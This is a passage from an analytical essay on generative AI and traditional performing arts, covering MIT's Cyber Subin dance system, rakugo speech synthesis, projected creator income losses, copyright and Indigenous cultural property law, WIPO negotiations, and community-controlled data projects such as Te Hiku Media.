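### Turning Thai dance into rules

The best-documented attempt to involve performers in such a model is *Cyber Subin*, a dance production by the Thai choreographer Pichet Klunchun and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Klunchun began training in khon at 16 under the master Chaiyot Khummanee, according to Arts at MIT's *Cyber Subin*.

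Thai classical dance builds on Mae Bot Yai, a set of 59 poses and movements. *AI as Ancestral Intelligence*, by Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, shows earlier records of the dance in a temple mural from 1782 and a photograph from 1923. These preserve a pose but not how a dancer gets into it. Film captured the movement, but only one version of it.

In 2017 Klunchun took the 59 movements apart to work out what a sixtieth might look like, and arrived at six principles. The MIT team then recorded dancers with motion capture and wrote a rule for each principle that changes the recorded movement. MIT Media Lab's *Cyber Subin* describes the rules, two of which share a method:

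| Principle | In the dance | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Parts of the body move with different dynamics | Speeds up or slows down each group of limbs |
| Circles and curves | Limbs follow rounded paths | Increases or reduces the curve in the recorded rotations |
| Axis points | Hands point towards reference points on the body | Draws the limbs gradually towards those points |
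| Synchronous limbs and shifting relations | Limbs move together, or one breaks away to attract attention | Delays some limbs relative to others |
| External body spaces | Empty space forms shapes around a held pose | Finds nearly still moments and lengthens them |

The rule for curves partly works by averaging neighbouring frames. Suppose an arm's angle in six frames is 0, 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90 degrees. If the software replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the two middle values become 22.5 and 67.5, so the arm turns more gradually. The same calculation would also smooth a soldier's salute, so the result is Thai because of the recorded movement and Klunchun's judgement that curves matter in it.

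The rule for energy leaves out part of what a dancer does. A dancer can put more energy into a pose without moving faster, by tensing her body. The virtual dancer has no muscles, so the software can only change its speed.

None of these rules came from training on examples, so *Cyber Subin* isn't a generative model in the usual sense, though its makers call it AI. They stress that Klunchun, not the software, discovered the structure. One benefit is that dancers can see which principle produced a movement and argue with it. But the software contains one choreographer's theory. Some critics think Thai classical dance has hardly developed since the early twentieth century, and Klunchun belongs to a movement that wants to change this. A more conservative master might have chosen other principles or objected to having any.

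Dancers rehearsed with the system for two weeks, changing the virtual dancer by voice. *AI as Ancestral Intelligence*, by Pataranutaporn and his co-workers, reports that the dancers first treated it as an instrument, then later borrowed some of its variations and rejected others. Changing the settings also led them to discuss why particular movements mattered. These discussions are probably the strongest evidence in the system's favour, since explaining a movement is part of teaching it. But the account comes from the people who made the work, including Klunchun, and does not measure what the dancers learned.

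An outside critic was less impressed by the premiere in Taipei in March 2024. Seeing Dance's *Cybernetics, dance and the future?* (2024) found the human dancers "way more interesting" than the virtual ones, which could only respond as programmed. Performers and audience members called out instructions such as "rotations, 85%", and the critic wanted to know what the 85 percent referred to. By MIT's account, zero leaves the recorded movement unchanged and 100 applies the rule fully, but the performance evidently didn't make this clear. The most amusing moment came when a dancer tried to respond at 200 percent, because a virtual body can do that easily and a human can't.

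A related website, *Text2Tradition* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), does use a language model. Experts in Thai dance performed all 59 movements for motion capture. A user types a story, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picks a sequence of movements to tell it and adjusts them with the six principles. For *Star Wars*, the model represented the destruction of the Death Star, a giant space station, with a movement about an elephant destroying a shed.

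The language model only chooses poses from a list, so it can't invent one with the wrong fingers, but it can still put the right poses in an order that makes no sense to a Thai dancer. Smooth transitions are essential to this dance. The paper presents three example dances without reporting what other masters thought of them. It argues that people should ask what such a translation gains as well as what it loses, which is reasonable for a new artwork but less reasonable for a record of the traditional dance.

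Another site, Open Dance Lab, lets anyone turn the poses around and adjust the principles. *AI as Ancestral Intelligence* suggests that users gain an intuitive grasp of the dance's logic that traditionally takes years of practice. Users may well learn to recognise the curves, but someone can learn what a slider does in an afternoon and still be unable to hold a pose, and the paper reports no test of anyone's dancing. School pupils who use the site do at least dance, making up their own pieces, often to pop music.

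Other dance projects have had less help from experts, or have used it differently. *Human-Machine Ritual* (2025) builds on a dancer's memories of which movements go with which sounds instead of fixed categories of dance and music. *AfroBeats Dance Movement Analysis Using Computer Vision* (2025) measures movement in video, but its researchers admit that they don't know enough about Ghanaian dance to interpret their measurements. *Generative AI-Assisted Chinese Classical Dance Choreography* draws on interviews with 12 experts about what makes AI-assisted choreography original. The paper concludes that the work needs distinctive cultural expression and a choreographer's own intention as well as new technique.

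Interviews like these show what experts value, but not whether a model's dances meet their standards. To find out, researchers could show masters both human and generated dances on identical virtual bodies, without saying which is which. The masters would then judge the choreography instead of the animation.

### Can a synthetic voice tell a rakugo story?

Kato and colleagues, who study rakugo, compared synthetic speech directly with professional storytellers to learn whether it could entertain people as well.

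Researchers couldn't train a model on commercial recordings because these contain echoes and laughter. So in 2017 they recorded 13.2 hours of clean speech from Yanagiya Sanza, a top-ranked performer with more than 20 years' experience, who told 25 traditional stories alone in a booth. Because there was no audience, a model trained on these recordings could not learn how Sanza responds to one.

The model turns the sounds of a written sentence into a chart of how strong each frequency band is at each moment, and a second network turns the chart into audio. A researcher also labelled the sentences with the speaker's age, sex and social rank, the distance to the listener, and conditions such as drunk, ghostly or teasing.

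In the first test, 183 people heard 13 short stories, the longest about two minutes. They compared twelve versions of the model with Sanza's own speech, which was passed through the same second network for fairness. Sanza scored higher for naturalness, entertainment, and how well listeners could tell the characters apart and follow the story. The detailed labels made no clear difference.

For a second test, Kato, Yasuda and colleagues recorded one performer of each rank telling a complete story, "Misomame" (*How Similar or Different Is Rakugo Speech Synthesizer to Professional Performers?*, 2020). Each of the 292 listeners heard either one of these recordings or a synthetic version. The synthetic voice averaged 4.0 out of 5 for naturalness, close to the human performers. On the other questions, including how entertaining it was, it scored lower than all three performers, even the zenza.

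Sounding human mattered less than the researchers had expected. Listeners' ratings for entertainment correlated at 0.60 with how well they understood the story and 0.49 with how easily they could tell the characters apart, but only 0.32 with naturalness. People who enjoy a story may rate everything about it more highly, so these figures don't prove what caused the enjoyment, but they suggest that a performance could still be dull even if the voice sounded perfectly human.

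"Misomame" has two characters, a boy and a middle-aged man. The model gave them more similar pitches than any of the performers did. Sanza makes his characters' voices less distinct than many storytellers do, and speaker-identification software found no clear division between his two characters, although it found one for the lower-ranked performers. Listeners could still tell Sanza's characters apart. He must have used subtler cues, and a model trained on his speech failed to reproduce them.

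The size of this gap is out of date. The second model trained on only 3.67 hours of speech, synthesis has improved a great deal since 2020, and a current system could probably give a boy and a man distinct voices. The test also included only one performer per rank, so it can't show what each rank is generally like. However, the model had an important advantage because the researchers copied the pauses between sentences from a human recording, so it didn't have to time the pause before a punchline.

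Timing depends on the audience as well as the text. Newer comedy systems have begun to account for the audience, though not in rakugo. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) describes an AI stand-up comedian that changes its personality according to the audience's reactions. It shows each line for four seconds, following a comedian's advice to leave enough space for laughter. A storyteller in a theatre can time the pause better by listening for the laugh and starting again as it fades.

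Live recordings could help a model learn this. *Timing is Everything* (2026) compares the pauses and speaking speed in more than a thousand Chinese stand-up performances with the votes of the live audiences. A similar collection for rakugo would have to keep the laughter that Kato and colleagues had to exclude. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) argues for testing comedy systems on paying audiences instead of online raters, who have less reason to care. Performers in rakugo theatres usually get about 15 minutes, which would be a fair test for a machine too. The machine would also need a body, because rakugo audiences watch the performer as well as listen.

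### Does imitation devalue a master's training?

Even if a machine passed that test, some artists would object that nobody should have built it. In *On an Ethical Use of Neural Networks*, Shukla and Chakraborty (2012) made this argument about the ragas of North Indian classical music. They accepted that a network might one day produce something very close to a celebrated artist's work, but they considered it unethical to build one that did. A master reaches that level through years of devotion, and they thought a "manufactured" copy would be a setback to that devotion and hurt the artists' feelings.

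They therefore modelled a raga's structure rather than any artist's performance. They took 240 notes of the raga Bageshree from a textbook and trained a tiny network to predict each note from the previous two. They thought the network had captured the structure, but its best predictions were wrong by an average of 2.07 semitones. Guessing that each note repeats the last gives an average error of 2.35 semitones on the same 240 notes. The experiment shows which kind of modelling they considered respectful, but gives little reason to think the network had learned the raga.

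The ethical argument has a weak point too. A copy doesn't undo the master's work, and people can admire an achievement that a machine can match. They still watch human chess champions, though programs have beaten the best players for decades. It is also unclear why a copy of a performance should insult an artist when a recording doesn't. Shukla and Chakraborty would presumably answer that a recording presents the artist's own playing, while a copy puts that style into music the artist never chose to play. This answer seems right when the artist is alive and objects, but it applies less clearly to a model that has learned from hundreds of players and imitates none in particular.

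Shukla and Chakraborty did approve of using neural networks to help people understand music or to shorten the very long training. Others had already tried something similar in dance. *An Extensive Review of Computational Dance Automation Techniques and Applications* (2019) describes a computer tutor for ballet, meant to give pupils the individual attention that a teacher with a large class can't.

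A practice aid is easiest to defend for work that pupils do alone between lessons. Software can point out that a knee is too straight or a note too low, and repeat the correction as often as needed. But a camera can't show whether a pupil is holding the pose with the wrong muscles, so she might practise the mistake all week. If the software replaced the teacher, nobody would catch that mistake. With shorter training, pupils might also lose more than drill, since an apprentice storyteller (zenza) who spends years around a master hears many performances and sees how he handles a bad night.

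The other defence is that a model could help people revive a lost tradition. The University of Athens' *Artificial intelligence* page says AI helps living heritage last by archiving and categorising it. By Taylor's distinction, this protects only the archive. An archive can be very valuable, and MIT Media Lab reports that dancers still use the techniques photographers recorded in the 1920s. But those dancers also had teachers. Anyone reviving a dance from data alone would have to guess at the effort, touch and breathing, and would probably do best if they already danced something similar.

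For this purpose, the original recordings matter more than a model trained on them, because a later dancer could mistake a movement the model invented for a master's. Kato and colleagues suggest that synthesis might let people hear a dead performer tell a story he or she never told. The result could be enjoyable, but it would be new material, not evidence of how the performer would have told it. As Le found for written knowledge, somebody still has to keep learning, or later models will have nothing new to learn from.

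### Fewer engagements, fewer apprentices

Performers can lose work to AI even if audiences prefer them. A hotel that wants traditional music in its lobby, or a producer making a tourism video, may be satisfied with a generated track. Some lacquer artisans had a similar worry about their design work. Undemanding jobs like these can matter a great deal to a tradition because they are often the jobs beginners get. In *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries*, Kiersten Beh, an illustrator in New Jersey, told Karim that established artists have loyal clients, whereas newcomers like her compete with AI directly.

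A modest fall in income can have a much larger effect on training. A troupe that earns $40,000 a year might need $30,000 to support its adult members and spend the other $10,000 on two apprentices. If its income fell by 24 percent, it would lose $9,600 and have $400 left for apprentices. The adults could keep performing as before, and audiences might notice nothing until those performers retired.

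The 24 percent figure is a widely reported projection. UNESCO's *Re|Shaping Policies for Creativity* (2026), published in February, covers more than 120 countries. It warns that by 2028 generative AI could cost music creators 24 percent of their revenue and people in film and television 21 percent, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). The report cites existing economic projections, as Tsimitakis (2026) notes in *AI set to slash creators’ revenues by up to 24% by 2028*; UNESCO did not measure these losses. The figures very probably come from CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), which gives the same two percentages. CISAC is an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers.

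In its *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), the consultancy PMP Strategy divided creators' revenue into segments, forecast each one to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist, and estimated what share AI would take. The estimates drew on market data, workshops and about 50 industry interviews. As an invented example, suppose streaming would bring in 60 of every 100 euros and AI takes 30 percent of it, while background music would bring in the other 40 and AI takes 15 percent. The total loss is 18 plus 6 euros, or 24 percent of revenue.

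The projection depends heavily on those percentages, which nobody could observe in 2024. CISAC also has an interest in the result because it campaigns for stronger protection of its members' rights. The projection could still be right, but there is reason to treat it as an informed guess.

The projected loss is also relative to a future without AI, not to what creators earn now. If royalties would otherwise have grown from 100 to 120, a 24 percent loss would leave them at 91.2, about 9 percent below today's level. That is serious, but much less than the "quarter of their earnings" that headlines suggest.

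Above all, the projection does not cover traditional performers. For music, it counts only royalties that collecting societies gather for creators. The figures leave out a khon dancer paid in cash for a temple festival and a fiddler who plays old tunes at weddings. Many traditional songs have no known author to receive royalties, and many countries have no effective society to collect them. PMP Strategy also left out voice cloning because it mostly concerns performers' rights, though a cloned voice may be the most direct competition for a storyteller or singer.

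Traditional performers could therefore lose more than 24 percent or much less. Families who hire dancers for a funeral or festival usually want them there in person, and a generated video can't replace them in a procession. Performers who depend on recordings, broadcasts and background music are more at risk.

To find out whether a model helps keep a performance tradition alive, researchers could count paid engagements and new apprentices instead of royalties. Tokyo rakugo would be a good place to start, because it has only about 600 professionals and a formal system of ranks. If fewer people became zenza, the apprentice rank, each year, the tradition would be in trouble even if its most famous performers still filled theatres.

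## Who controls a tradition once a model has learned from it?

The storyteller Yanagiya Sanza could choose whether to record his repertoire for the rakugo researchers, and he agreed. Most generative models learn from pictures, recordings and texts that companies collected in bulk, and the people who made that material rarely had such a choice. A carver or singer who objects afterwards will usually turn first to copyright law, which often gives them little help.

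### Why copyright fits badly

Copyright lets the author of a work control copying for a limited time. An Australian case shows how far this can help a clan protect one of its designs. In 1978 Johnny Bulun Bulun painted magpie geese and water lilies at a waterhole in Arnhem Land, in the country's far north. The waterhole is a creation site of his people, the Ganalbingu, and their law determines who may paint it and how. When a company later imported fabric printed with the picture, Bulun Bulun and George Milpurrurru, a senior Ganalbingu man, sued.

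The company admitted that it had infringed Bulun Bulun's copyright. Milpurrurru's claim was harder because he argued that the Ganalbingu people as a whole had rights in the painting. In 1998 a Federal Court judge rejected this, since the law gives copyright to the author and Bulun Bulun alone had painted the picture. But the judge also found that an artist in this position has a duty to his people not to exploit the painting in ways that break their law, and to take reasonable steps against anyone who copies it. If he failed to take those steps, the clan might be able to go to court itself.

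Suppose someone asks an image generator for geese and lilies at a waterhole, in the style of an Arnhem Land bark painting. The clan would face two problems. The law recognises an author for each painting of the waterhole but not for the inherited design, which the Ganalbingu trace to their ancestors. Copyright also expires, in Australia usually 70 years after the author's death, while the Ganalbingu's responsibility for the waterhole has no end date. Bulun Bulun died in 2010, so protection for his painting will end after 2080.

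The third problem matters most for AI. Copyright protects an artist's particular expression but leaves the subject, technique and style free for anyone to use. A generated picture with different geese in different places would probably not infringe, even with the same fine cross-hatching. But to the clan, the cross-hatching may be what identifies the design as theirs.

The artist's heirs might have a better claim over the training itself, because a developer has to copy a picture to train on it. Courts in several countries are still deciding when that copying is lawful. Even if the heirs won, the copyright would belong to them, not the clan, and would eventually expire. The generated picture may have no copyright of its own, since courts in the United States require a human author. That doesn't help the Ganalbingu, because a seller can print the picture on tea towels without owning any rights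 in it.

A few countries have passed laws to protect Indigenous arts. Panama's 2000 law lets Indigenous peoples register collective rights in designs such as the mola, the layered textile of the Guna. New Zealand's 2014 law on the haka "Ka Mate" only requires certain commercial users to credit its composer, the chief Te Rauparaha, and his tribe, Ngāti Toa, so the tribe can't use it to forbid a performance. The United States bans selling something falsely as Native American work, but the ban doesn't cover honestly labelled imitations. Any of these laws would be hard to enforce against a model trained abroad.

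### Heritage claims that go further

Lawyers call a community's songs, designs, dances and stories traditional cultural expressions. Many have no known author, and most are far older than any copyright term. Lawyers usually distinguish them from traditional knowledge, such as how to prepare a medicine from a plant, though a song that teaches the recipe can be both.

Australians use a broader term, Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), which the lawyer Terri Janke set out in a 1998 report, *Our Culture: Our Future*. ICIP covers Indigenous people's claims to control their whole heritage, including languages, sacred sites, ancestral remains and the records that outsiders have made of them. A museum may own the copyright in a recording of a ceremony because its employee made the recording. Under ICIP, the performers would still have a say in who hears it. Australian law protects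 parts of this heritage, but courts will not enforce ICIP as a whole. Communities and institutions instead write its claims into protocols and contracts.

The main standard in such protocols is free, prior and informed consent, which the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) applies to cultural property. The community must be asked before the project starts, know what it would be agreeing to, and be free to refuse without pressure. The Declaration isn't a treaty, so it binds governments only as far as they build it into their own law.

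AI makes it difficult for a community to give informed consent. An archive that asks to put 40 songs on a website can say fairly precisely what will happen to them. A company that asks to train a general music model on the same songs can't, because users will decide later what to generate, and the company may sell the model or build another on top of it. A community could still give informed consent to a narrower request, such as a model that only transcribes speech and stays on one organisation's servers.

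### Twenty-five years of talks at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, has discussed international rules for this heritage since 2001. The talks have produced one treaty, in May 2024, on genetic resources and the traditional knowledge associated with them. According to JD Supra, the treaty creates a "new disclosure requirement for patent applicants" whose inventions are based on either. For example, a company that wants to patent a drug derived from a plant will have to disclose where the plant came from, or which Indigenous people supplied the knowledge.

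The treaty doesn't cover songs, designs, dances or stories. It also concerns patents, and a company doesn't need a patent to train a model on someone's music. Even for patents, it requires applicants only to disclose a source, not to ask the source for permission.

The treaty needs 15 parties before it takes effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists many countries that signed on the first day, but a signature doesn't count towards the 15. Peru ratified on 8 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Peru Ratifies WIPO Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge* (2026) called another step towards entry into force, but WIPO's notice of the ratification (2026) confirmed that the treaty did not yet have 15 parties.

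The talks on cultural expressions continue separately. WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026) describes a session of the responsible committee in Geneva from 4 to 13 March 2026, where delegates spent eight days negotiating four articles on the aims of protection, what it should cover, what qualifies and who benefits. They reached no consensus, according to Third World Network (2026), and the committee passed both drafts on unchanged to a session tentatively planned for September.

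One dispute was over who holds the heritage. Some countries fear that an international definition of beneficiaries would cover too few or too many groups within their borders, and want to settle the question in national law. According to a WIPO document from the session, participants could not reconcile their views on "who can legitimately hold" such knowledge and expressions. A treaty can hardly require developers to get consent until its drafters agree on whose consent is needed.

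Governments also disagree on whether the result should be binding. The WIPO committee's mandate for 2026 and 2027 is to finalise an agreement on one or more legal instruments "without prejudging the nature of outcome(s)", so the result could be a binding treaty or a recommendation. The European Union and its member states want any instrument to be non-binding and flexible, according to the Council of the EU (2025). Knowledge Ecology International's *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026), a statement by a campaign group, proposes separate instruments for knowledge and for cultural expressions because the two raise different issues. Separating them might speed up the negotiations, but it would also remove a bargaining chip from countries that care about both. After 25 years of talks, it is hard to be confident about any timetable.

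### Complaints about imitation

Meanwhile, people sell imitations. Koyah Morgan-Banke, who objected to machine-made formline, is also a fashion model. Ha-Shilth-Sa reports that she now competes with computer-generated models for jobs and has to be careful about what she signs. She studies neuroscience and is excited about what AI can do for data analysis, but finds its effect on creative work "horrifying".

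Morgan-Banke has a stronger legal claim over her face than over her art. Many countries restrict the commercial use of an identifiable person's face, and a modelling contract can forbid an agency to make a digital copy. Formline belongs to no single person or nation, and a model can generate a formline design without copying any particular work. She could sue over a copy of one of her own designs, but probably not over a picture that only looks like the work of someone from her coast.

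Her account is good evidence of what the imitations mean to an artist who grew up with the style, but it can't show how much income formline artists have lost, which nobody seems to have measured.

Australia has better figures, though they predate generative AI. The Productivity Commission, a government research body, estimated in 2022 that fakes made up more than half of spending on Indigenous-style souvenirs and similar goods in 2019–20. Sellers can now generate the patterns without a painter. By 2024 Adobe's stock-image library was offering AI-generated pictures labelled as Indigenous Australians. When software draws body paint on an imaginary elder, the pattern may be meaningless, or it may be one that only a particular family has the right to wear. Earlier tests found that image models similarly added national symbols and wrong clothing.

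Australian consumer law can deal with false claims that a product is Aboriginal work. In 2018 the Federal Court found that a wholesaler, Birubi Art, had misled buyers by presenting boomerangs and other goods made in Indonesia as Aboriginal work, and it later imposed a penalty of A$2.3 million. The case was about Birubi's claims to buyers, not its use of the designs. Consumer law therefore probably doesn't prevent a shop from selling an AI-generated pattern as "Aboriginal-inspired AI art", because that description is accurate.

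### Payment or permission in Australia

On 24 November 2026, the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Recommendation 31 is the most relevant to training. Bansal (2026) explains in *AI is learning from creators’ work* that the committee wants the government to give rights holders and creators an "easier and fairer" way to collect payment from companies that train large language models in Australia. The committee also calls for strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Related recommendations cover transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses.

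The committee didn't say how the payments would work. The government is still consulting and expects draft legislation in early 2027. Bansal also sees a conflict between payment and permission, because a payment scheme would let training go ahead once a company has paid. Four days before the report came out, the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on the basis that they should have asked permission first.

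Creators' organisations want AI companies to get permission before training on creators' work. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS, the society that collects royalties for Australian songwriters, welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. A few weeks earlier, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, had written to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. It objected to the government considering statutory licensing, under which the law grants the licence and the owner can't refuse. Another option was extended collective licensing, in which a society such as APRA AMCOS can license the work of people who never joined it. The coalition reminded Albanese that in July he had called training without the artist's control "theft".

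The choice between payment and permission matters even more for traditional heritage than for pop songs. A songwriter who loses the right to refuse under a compulsory licence is still paid. A clan may get neither payment nor the right to refuse, because "rights holders and creators" doesn't obviously include people whose design has no living author. And if only initiated men may hear a song, no fee would make up for a public imitation of it. Parliament could exempt restricted material from any compulsory licence and let communities claim payments for designs and songs that copyright doesn't cover.

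Recommendation 31 also applies only to language models, at least as Bansal reports it, and only to training in Australia. A company that trained an image model in Texas on bark paintings would fall outside it for both reasons.

Besides payment, Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) calls for Indigenous people to have formal decision-making roles in regulating AI. It also calls for every AI system to respect Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that a people should govern data about itself. Covering every system is ambitious because a hospital scheduling program and a generator of dot paintings raise very different problems, and a regulator would have to choose which systems to address first.

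### Te Hiku Media's speech data

Some communities have built AI themselves instead of waiting for the law. The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five local tribes. It had decades of recordings of elders speaking te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them.

A speech model learns from recordings matched with exact text, and very few of these existed in te reo. In 2018 Te Hiku asked the public to read sentences aloud through a website. Within ten days about 2,500 people had recorded some 200,000 phrases, or just over 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku later reported that its system transcribed te reo with 92 percent accuracy and mixed te reo and English speech with 82 percent accuracy.

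People contributed recordings partly because they knew who was asking. Te Hiku refused to sell the recordings to outside companies and wrote its own terms, the Kaitiakitanga Licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian and doesn't claim to own it. Users need Te Hiku's permission, may not use the data for purposes such as surveillance, and must ensure that benefits go back to the people it came from.

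Software companies often release their code under open licences that let anyone use it for any purpose. Te Hiku decided against this, reasoning that a large company would have the money and staff to exploit open Māori data long before most Māori could. As a result, even well-meaning researchers have to ask for permission, and they may have to wait or be refused.

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. By OpenAI's figures, that included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected. OpenAI didn't say whose recordings they were. Te Hiku's staff criticised the company for using the language without asking its speakers. Anyone, including te reo speakers, can download and use Whisper without paying or asking permission.

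A royalty would not have changed much. If OpenAI had divided $10 million by hours of audio, 300 hours would have earned about $4,400, or less than two dollars for each of the 2,500 people who recorded phrases. Te Hiku gained more by keeping control, because it has its own model, staff who know how to improve it, and a say in what others build with its recordings.

Te Hiku is unusual, though. It had an archive, engineers, public trust and an official language with many thousands of speakers. A community of 400 people with one part-time archivist couldn't do the same alone, and might do better to join with others or work with a university under similar terms. Speech recognition is also easier to agree on than generation. Many people who wouldn't object to a correct transcript of an elder's story might object to a new story in the elder's voice.

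### The Yawanawa and Refik Anadol

The Yawanawa, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, chose to work with an outsider, the digital artist Refik Anadol, who visited their village of Aldeia Sagrada in 2023. He used paintings by two sisters, Nawashahu and Mukashahu Yawanawa, as source images for an AI model that turns readings from a nearby weather station into moving abstract pictures. The resulting collection, *Winds of Yawanawa*, contains 1,000 digital works.

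In December 2026 the collection went on show at Art Basel Miami Beach, with new canvases by the sisters and prints of their drawings. The proceeds reportedly support the Yawanawa's cultural preservation and community work (Di Liscia, 2026, *Why Did an Amazonian Indigenous Group Partner With Refik Anadol on AI*). The sisters are named as artists, unlike the people whose designs stock-image libraries and general image models draw on.

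Di Liscia asked the participants how a project about protecting the forest could use AI, given that AI needs data centres, minerals, energy and water, and some of these come from Indigenous land.

Chief Nixiwaka Yawanawa answered that technology will keep growing even if Indigenous peoples stay out of it, and that those inside "can carry the voice of the forest to where decisions are made". He said the Yawanawa can't answer for the technology industry, but asked people who work with technology to look at the places its minerals and water come from. Chief Putanny Yawanawa, a spiritual leader, said Anadol had brought the work back to support their territory, so at least part of the money from the technology goes to the forest and the people who care for it.

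Mariana Maia, who helped set up the collaboration, called the contradiction real and said that the project's benefits don't cancel out the environmental harm. But she argued that Indigenous peoples shouldn't have to avoid new technology to be consistent in defending their land, and that taking part doesn't mean endorsing the whole industry.

Her second point is persuasive, since nobody expects a painter in Berlin to give up computers before speaking about the climate. Nixiwaka's argument depends on whether taking part gives the Yawanawa influence, and an exhibition at an art fair may give them little say in where companies build data centres. João Harres, of the Yawanawa's partner Instituto Nixiwaka, made the more practical suggestion that projects using natural resources should at least put part of their profits into preserving what is left.

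The Yawanawa can consent to the use of their own designs, but not on behalf of another people whose river cools a data centre. Di Liscia's question was largely about those other people. One artwork uses a tiny share of that water, so the objection is more about the good publicity the industry gets than about the project's own footprint.

### Can a licence bind a trained model?

Te Hiku's terms and the Yawanawa's reasons both resemble the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, communities should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it. Those who handle the data should be able to show how their work supports the community, and should judge the harms and benefits of current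 and later uses from the community's point of view.

The alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easy to use but doesn't address whom that use might harm. A folk-song archive can follow both by publishing its full catalogue and requiring a request form for some of the recordings.

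The CARE principles carry no penalties, so communities have to write them into contracts. This works well with a partner who signs one. The Yawanawa could, for example, require an artist to use a model only for the agreed works, report every sale, and delete the model afterwards. But if a company downloaded the same paintings from a gallery's website without signing a contract, the community would have to rely on copyright, with its gaps, or on the gallery's terms of use.

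A community may have no rights over a model even if it can prove that its recordings were in the training data. In November 2025 a London judge ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy of the photographs it had learned from, because it didn't store them. A week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of certain German song lyrics, since users could get them back almost word for word with simple prompts. The rulings concerned different works and laws, but together they suggest that a community has a better case if a model reproduces its songs than if it has only learned their style, which is usually what communities are worried about.

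Removing the material is difficult too. Training on one song slightly changes a great many of a model's parameters, and training on other songs changes the same parameters again, so no song has its own place in the model. The reliable method is to train a new model without the song, which can cost millions of dollars for a large system. Researchers have developed cheaper techniques, called machine unlearning, that adjust the parameters to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The model may stop reproducing a song but still retain some of what it learned from it, and further training sometimes brings the material back.

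Regulators can still order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. A court could order the same for a model trained on sacred songs if the law gave the community an enforceable right. But nobody could recall the copies of a model like Whisper that people around the world have already downloaded.

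A licence is most effective before training starts. The strongest protection is to keep recordings on the community's own servers and let outsiders use a finished tool without seeing the data. This doesn't protect material that is already online, which for many traditions includes a century of museum photographs and field recordings that outsiders made.

### Borrowing and change

Strict control also has drawbacks, and not only for companies. People have always borrowed from other traditions. The bouzouki, a Greek instrument, entered Irish music in the 1960s and is now common there, and no one in Greece had to approve it. In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued against treating a culture as the property of the group it came from, partly because most living cultures are already mixed. The anthropologist Michael F. Brown took Indigenous complaints seriously in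 *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), but he preferred case-by-case negotiation because he feared that broad ownership rules would create a bureaucracy that freezes culture and restricts public discussion.

A permission rule could also hurt the community's own members. A young embroiderer who wants to try an unusual pattern might need approval from a committee that dislikes such patterns. UNESCO's definition of living heritage includes constant change, so a rule that protected only the approved form would work against safeguarding.

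Withholding data from AI models has a further drawback. People will ask for pictures and songs from a tradition whether or not the model knows it, and most systems will produce something. The Rohingya user could not get a recognisable picture because the model had too little data. A community that withholds everything may avoid exploitation but find its tradition caricatured.

These are good arguments against total control, but they apply less strongly to companies than to people. The Irish musicians who took up the bouzouki had to learn it, played it among others who could object, and left Greek players as free and as well paid as before. A company can train a model on a whole tradition in a few days without meeting any of the people who practise it, then sell imitations that compete with their work. A rule could reasonably let singers, students and small workshops borrow freely while requiring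 permission for large-scale training.

The rule can also vary with the material. The organisation Local Contexts offers labels that communities attach to digital records, for instance to ask for credit, to mark material as sacred, or to say that people should hear a song only in a certain season. The labels have no legal force of their own, but developers could use them to see which recordings to leave out, and a company that ignored them couldn't claim it hadn't known what the community wanted.

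### Who may consent for a divided community?

Any system of permission needs someone to give it, and another Australian case shows how that can go wrong. The Galpu clan authorised one of its members, the artist Terry Yumbulul, to make a Morning Star pole, a ceremonial object. He licensed the design through an agency, and in 1988 the Reserve Bank of Australia printed it on a ten-dollar note. Members of his clan criticised him for letting it appear on money. Yumbulul went to court, saying he had misunderstood the agreement, but lost in 1991 because, as the author, he had been legally entitled to grant the licence. The judge acknowledged that copyright law didn't adequately recognise the community's claims.

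The bank had permission from someone who could grant it under copyright law but not under Galpu law. An AI developer could easily repeat this by paying one willing singer for songs that belong to twenty families.

Asking everybody creates a different problem, because whoever chooses the approval rule largely decides the outcome. Suppose ten families share a song and each has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a project, independently of the others. If all ten must agree, the chance of approval is only about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). If any one family can approve, the project is practically certain to go ahead, even though the families' opinions are the same. Governments also sometimes claim to speak for a community, and UNESCO's own evaluators have struggled with whether they can.

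Many communities already decide how their traditions may be used, through elders, a council or the families who own a crest, and outsiders should normally follow that process. It isn't always fair, because women, young people and members who have moved away may have little influence. The Nigerian group that judged Gemini's pictures, for example, would have outvoted the one woman who found a portrait demeaning. A developer can't make a community's decisions fair, but it can ask who was left out and record their objections.

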